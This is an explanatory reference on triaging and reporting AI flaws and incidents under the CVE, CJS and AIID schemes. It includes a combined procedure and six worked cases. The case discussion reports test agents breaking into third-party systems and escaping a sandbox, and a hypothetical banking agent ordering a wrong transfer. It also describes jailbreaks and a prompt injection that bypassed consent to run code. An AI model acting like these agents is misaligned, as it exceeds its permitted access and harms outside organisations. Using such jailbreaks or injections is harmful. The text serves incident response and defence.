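The new form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The basic ones cover the system, the type of flaw, what happened and its effects. Reporters can add steps for reproducing the problem, or a session identifier that helps a developer find the relevant logs. Developers also wanted to know how the person accessed the model, since the same Claude model may behave differently on Anthropic's website and inside another company's programming tool.

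Three yes-or-no questions come first:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does the report involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. If the third answer is yes, the procedure stops the submission and refers the person to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

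The classification depends on how accurately the reporter answers the questions. A sample report accompanying *FLARE-AI* describes researchers extracting part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the company's public interface. It lists "testing" as the detection method but also records real-world harm and labels the case a real-world incident. An AIID editor would more likely file such a research demonstration as an issue. The second question is also too broad, because a malicious actor could use almost any serious AI flaw.

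Reporters can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The software suggests recipients, so a report about one company's model can also reach a coordinator such as CERT/CC. By default, the software keeps no copy, which protects reporters but prevents the form's operators from comparing reports and noticing when two minor flaws are dangerous together.

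Recipients still do most of the triage. The form includes separate estimates of harm to individuals and to society, after academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery might do little harm to one user but a lot across millions. It does not calculate a severity score or prepare a legal filing for a regulator. The team consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

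On 26 June, while the export controls on Fable 5 were still in force, the US think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a more centralised system for handling jailbreaks. The US government would have one process for receiving reports of new jailbreak incidents, assessing their severity and choosing a proportionate response. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were gaining ground.

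A government office that received every company's reports could spot a technique that worked on all their models. The online form can send a report straight to the developers concerned, and it accepts many more kinds of problem, such as a false legal citation, which an office concerned with national security would have little use for.

### A combined procedure

The following procedure is original to this reference and combines the rules described in earlier sections. No organisation has adopted or tested it. It is for someone who has just received a report and does not yet know which rules apply.

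1. Is there an event, or only a flaw? An event needs an entry with a date and the people affected, while a flaw needs one that identifies the product. If thieves have already exploited a flaw, staff should open one of each and link them.
2. Which policy or boundary did someone cross? It could be a permission check, a content rule or a court's rules on evidence. If staff cannot name one, and nobody suffered or nearly suffered harm, they probably have an ordinary bug.
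3. Does a record already cover it? Staff should search for the product, the cause and the event, and ask the reporter who else has the report. The CVE Program recommends that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) ask the same question, to avoid giving one flaw two identifiers.
4. What does the flaw add to an attacker's other routes? Staff should list and date the alternatives they considered. An alternative can lower the severity, but it should not remove the record unless the attacker already had the authority to do the harm.
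5. What prevented harm? Staff should note whether it was luck, an outsider or a designed safeguard, and how many other safeguards remained.
6. Who else must act? The answer may include victims, customers, other developers and regulators.

The first three answers determine the record. The next two, together with any harm that has already occurred, help determine severity, and the last determines who to notify. These outputs should stay separate because a flaw can deserve a record even if it isn't urgent, and a victim may need a warning before anyone has decided which database should hold the record.

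Staff don't have to finish the questions in order. If an AI agent has just copied passwords from another company, staff should contact that company at once and work out the severity later.

The severity output should also name the scale used, because "critical" describes a different danger under CVSS than under CJS. Some events fit neither scale, and for those a sentence describing the harm is more useful than a made-up number.

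### Six cases under the existing rules

Four of the cases have close real counterparts. The universal jailbreak and the action stopped by a safeguard are hypothetical.

| Case | CVE record | CJS level | AIID | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak that weaker models can match | Probably not | CJS-0 | Issue at most | No |
| An unpublished universal jailbreak for hacking | Probably not | Probably high, if it adds capability | Nothing while unpublished | Probably not |
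| A prompt injection that runs code | Yes | Outside the scale | Issue until exploited | Only after exploitation, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| A false citation filed in court | No | Outside the scale | Incident | Probably not under AI reporting laws |
| A test agent that enters a third party's system | Possibly for a flaw it exploited | Outside the scale | Incident | Unclear in the EU, probably not in California |
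| An unsafe action stopped by the system's own safeguard | No | Outside the scale | Usually nothing | No |

The combined procedure gives these outputs:

| Case | Record | Severity | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Flaw, with the date and the models compared | CJS-0, provisionally | The model's developer |
| Universal jailbreak | Flaw, kept confidential | High, if the model offers more than existing tools | The developer, then others whose models may be affected |
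| Prompt injection | Flaw, public | Critical under CVSS | Everyone who needs to upgrade |
| False citation | Event | Depends on its effect on the case | The court, the client and the other side |
| Test agent | Event, plus any software flaw it used | Depends on what it reached or changed | The organisation it entered, the maker of any flawed software, and regulators where required |
| Stopped action | Event, kept internally | Low, unless only one safeguard remained | The team responsible for the system |

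### The two jailbreaks

The first case is based on Amazon's Fable 5 finding and needs little attention under most of the rules. The technique got past a safeguard, but the CVE rules generally exclude ways of getting around imperfect filters, and no one is known to have been harmed. According to Anthropic's evidence, other models could produce the same output, so the technique added no capability.

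The US government nevertheless imposed export controls because it was concerned about what else the technique might unlock. The answer to the procedure's fourth question should therefore cover both what the researchers obtained and how far anyone has tried to push the technique. If nobody has tried it on harder tasks, a CJS-0 rating should stay provisional. Keeping the record also lets staff reconsider the rating if the weaker models gain better safeguards and stop being an alternative.

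The universal jailbreak could be much more dangerous, but it might leave no public record. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that unlocks almost every kind of hacking help and reports it only to the developer. A CNA would probably treat it as a way around an imperfect safeguard. Even if the CNA found a specific fault in the filter, it could not assign an identifier while everyone intended to keep the flaw private. The AIID relies on public sources, so its editors would have nothing to file. The reporting laws mostly depend on harm, and this jailbreak has not caused any.

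Only the CJS scale measures the danger directly, and its rating still depends on what the model can do. The jailbreak would score highly for breadth, but 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter kept it secret. If the model could do only what existing tools can, Anthropic would rate even a universal jailbreak CJS-0. If the model offered expert help that nobody could get elsewhere, the rating could be high, and an assessor could raise it further if the developer had no quick way to stop the technique.

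A confidential central office would be most useful in this case. Other developers may need to test their own models, but sending the full prompt to dozens of organisations would make a leak more likely. The design in *FLARE-AI* partly allows for this by giving developers full technical details but incident databases only public information. A first notice could go further by describing the type of weakness but withholding the prompt until the recipient had a secure way to receive it.

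### The prompt injection and the false citation

The flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools clearly belongs in the CVE system, because an attacker could get past a consent request and run code, and customers had to upgrade. CJS, which rates ways of getting forbidden hacking help from a model, doesn't apply because this attack used an agent against its own user.

If no one is known to have exploited the flaw, the AIID would treat it as an issue. If thieves used it to steal a company's files, the AIID would treat the theft as an incident, and the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline could apply. The CVE record would still describe the same flaw.

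A false citation produces almost the opposite result. In their advice on titles, Atherton and McGregor use the real example of an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. No attacker gained access to anything, so a CNA would have no security impact to record. The AIID would still count the case as an incident because the firm had filed the motion.

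AIID editors would not guess which company made the tool if the sources did not identify it. This makes the record more reliable but less useful to developers, because a company cannot investigate its model's legal errors if nobody knows its model made them.

None of the main AI reporting duties is likely to apply to such a filing. A drafting tool that a lawyer uses is probably not a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, and a false citation would rarely cause the kinds of harm that the other laws cover. The lawyer would normally still have to correct the filing under professional or court rules. Staff using the procedure should therefore also check rules outside AI law to see who must act.

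### The test agent and the stopped action

Anthropic's three intrusions show why a test can count as an event. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Nobody had used a jailbreak to get past those filters, so the CJS scale did not apply.

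The CVE rules apply to products, and an agent's decision to enter a system is not by itself a vulnerability in a product. One of the three models was for internal research, and the rules recommend against assigning identifiers for products that have never been publicly available. However, an agent may reveal a flaw that does qualify. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test through a previously unknown flaw in a tool for fetching software packages, and that flaw could have its own CVE record regardless of what anyone concluded about the agents.

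AIID editors have a stronger reason to record the intrusions, since Atherton and McGregor list actual unauthorised access as one of the results that can turn a vulnerability into an incident. The model that stopped after breaking into a company's application would probably qualify too, though the harm was smaller. Whether the law requires a report is less clear, because the main laws cover particular kinds of harm and the EU's reporting duty may not apply to unreleased models. The organisation whose system the agent entered needs a warning in any case.

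In the last case, the hypothetical bank gives an AI agent access to its payment software. The agent misunderstands a request and orders a transfer from the wrong customer's account, but an automatic permission check rejects it. The permission check worked, so there is no vulnerability to record on these facts. The AIID would usually exclude the event because a built-in safeguard stopped the transfer. Wei and Heim would count it as a near-miss under their wider definition.

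The bank should keep an internal record because its engineers may learn from it why the agent chose the wrong account. If three other safeguards remained, the engineers could deal with the error during ordinary maintenance. They should act sooner if the permission check was the last safeguard, or if the agent responded by looking for another way to make the payment. The bank would have to tell the agent's supplier if only the supplier could correct the behaviour.

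### What a threshold costs

A company may receive too many findings to investigate them all fully. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has 1,000 findings and 50 of them matter, but nobody knows which. Staff spend six minutes recording each finding and giving it a rough score, or 100 hours in total. A full review takes four hours per finding.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Findings that get a full review | 400 | 100 |
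| Hours of full review | 1,600 | 400 |
| Important findings caught | 48 | 35 |
| Important findings missed | 2 | 15 |

The low cut-off catches 13 more important findings but takes another 1,200 hours of work, or about 92 hours for each extra finding. The extra work is well worth doing if each finding would otherwise let a thief empty customers' accounts, but not if each would cause only an hour's inconvenience.

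The result also depends on how many findings matter. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 do, and the rough scores are as accurate as before. The low cut-off still requires about 1,200 extra hours, but it now catches only two or three more important findings on average, which is about 460 hours for each one. If a company received many poor AI-written reports, the share of findings that matter could fall this far, and the same cut-off would then take five times as many hours for each extra important finding.

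Staff time may be the tighter limit. In the first example, there were 50 important findings. If the team has only 800 hours for full reviews, the low cut-off leaves it with 400 findings and time to review only half of them. Reviewing in random order, it will catch about 24 important ones, fewer than the 35 it would have caught with the high cut-off. A lower cut-off can therefore lead to more missed cases when the team can't review every finding.

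The team can avoid that by reviewing the findings with the highest scores first. It would review the same 100 findings that pass the high cut-off, then use its remaining time on another 100. Even if it chose those at random from the other 300, it would catch about 39 important findings. Review order can matter as much as the cut-off.

The company can set a high cut-off for full review and still keep records of the findings that fall below it. It has already spent the 100 hours needed to log all 1,000 findings. Keeping the records lets staff return to a missed case when someone exploits it or a similar report arrives, instead of having to discover the same flaw again. Records can also be useful to people who never repair the system. For example, Wei and Heim mention insurers, who could use incident information to estimate risks.

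Notifications also need their own threshold. A team might reasonably wait a month to review a minor flaw in its own product, but if an agent has another company's passwords, the team should tell that company sooner.

### Answers that depend on judgement

Some answers in the six cases depend on facts that a competent person can check, such as whether a lawyer filed the citation. An engineer can test whether the prompt injection runs code and search for an existing CVE record.

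Classifying jailbreaks takes more judgement. A CNA has to decide whether a content rule is a security policy and whether a weakness in a filter is specific enough to record. A CJS assessor has to decide which attackers to consider and what other tools they could realistically use.

The stopped action would be harder to classify if a bank employee rather than an automatic check had rejected the payment, because editors could disagree about whether the employee was part of the system. The hardest judgements about the test agent are legal.

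Other answers are uncertain because evidence is missing, a problem Paeth and colleagues consider partly unavoidable. If the bank kept no record of the agent's instructions, its engineers might never learn whether the wrong transfer came from the model, the payment software or an employee's badly worded request.

The organisations also handle doubt differently. The CVE Program recommends assigning an identifier when a CNA still cannot decide after a reasonable effort. Atherton and McGregor instead tell people who are unsure about the boundaries of an AIID record to preserve the source and ask for editorial review rather than guess. A CJS assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. The same doubt about one case could therefore lead to a CVE identifier, a wait for an AIID editor and a higher CJS rating.

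The combined procedure would keep a record in doubtful cases, give a range for severity and warn anyone who might need to protect themselves. Staff would also write down the assumption that decided each answer, such as "other models can do this" or "the employee was outside the system". A later reviewer could then change one assumption without starting again. These notes could also help improve the rules, because the CVE Program must consider updating its rules if people come to agree about a kind of "Vulnerability-like" issue.
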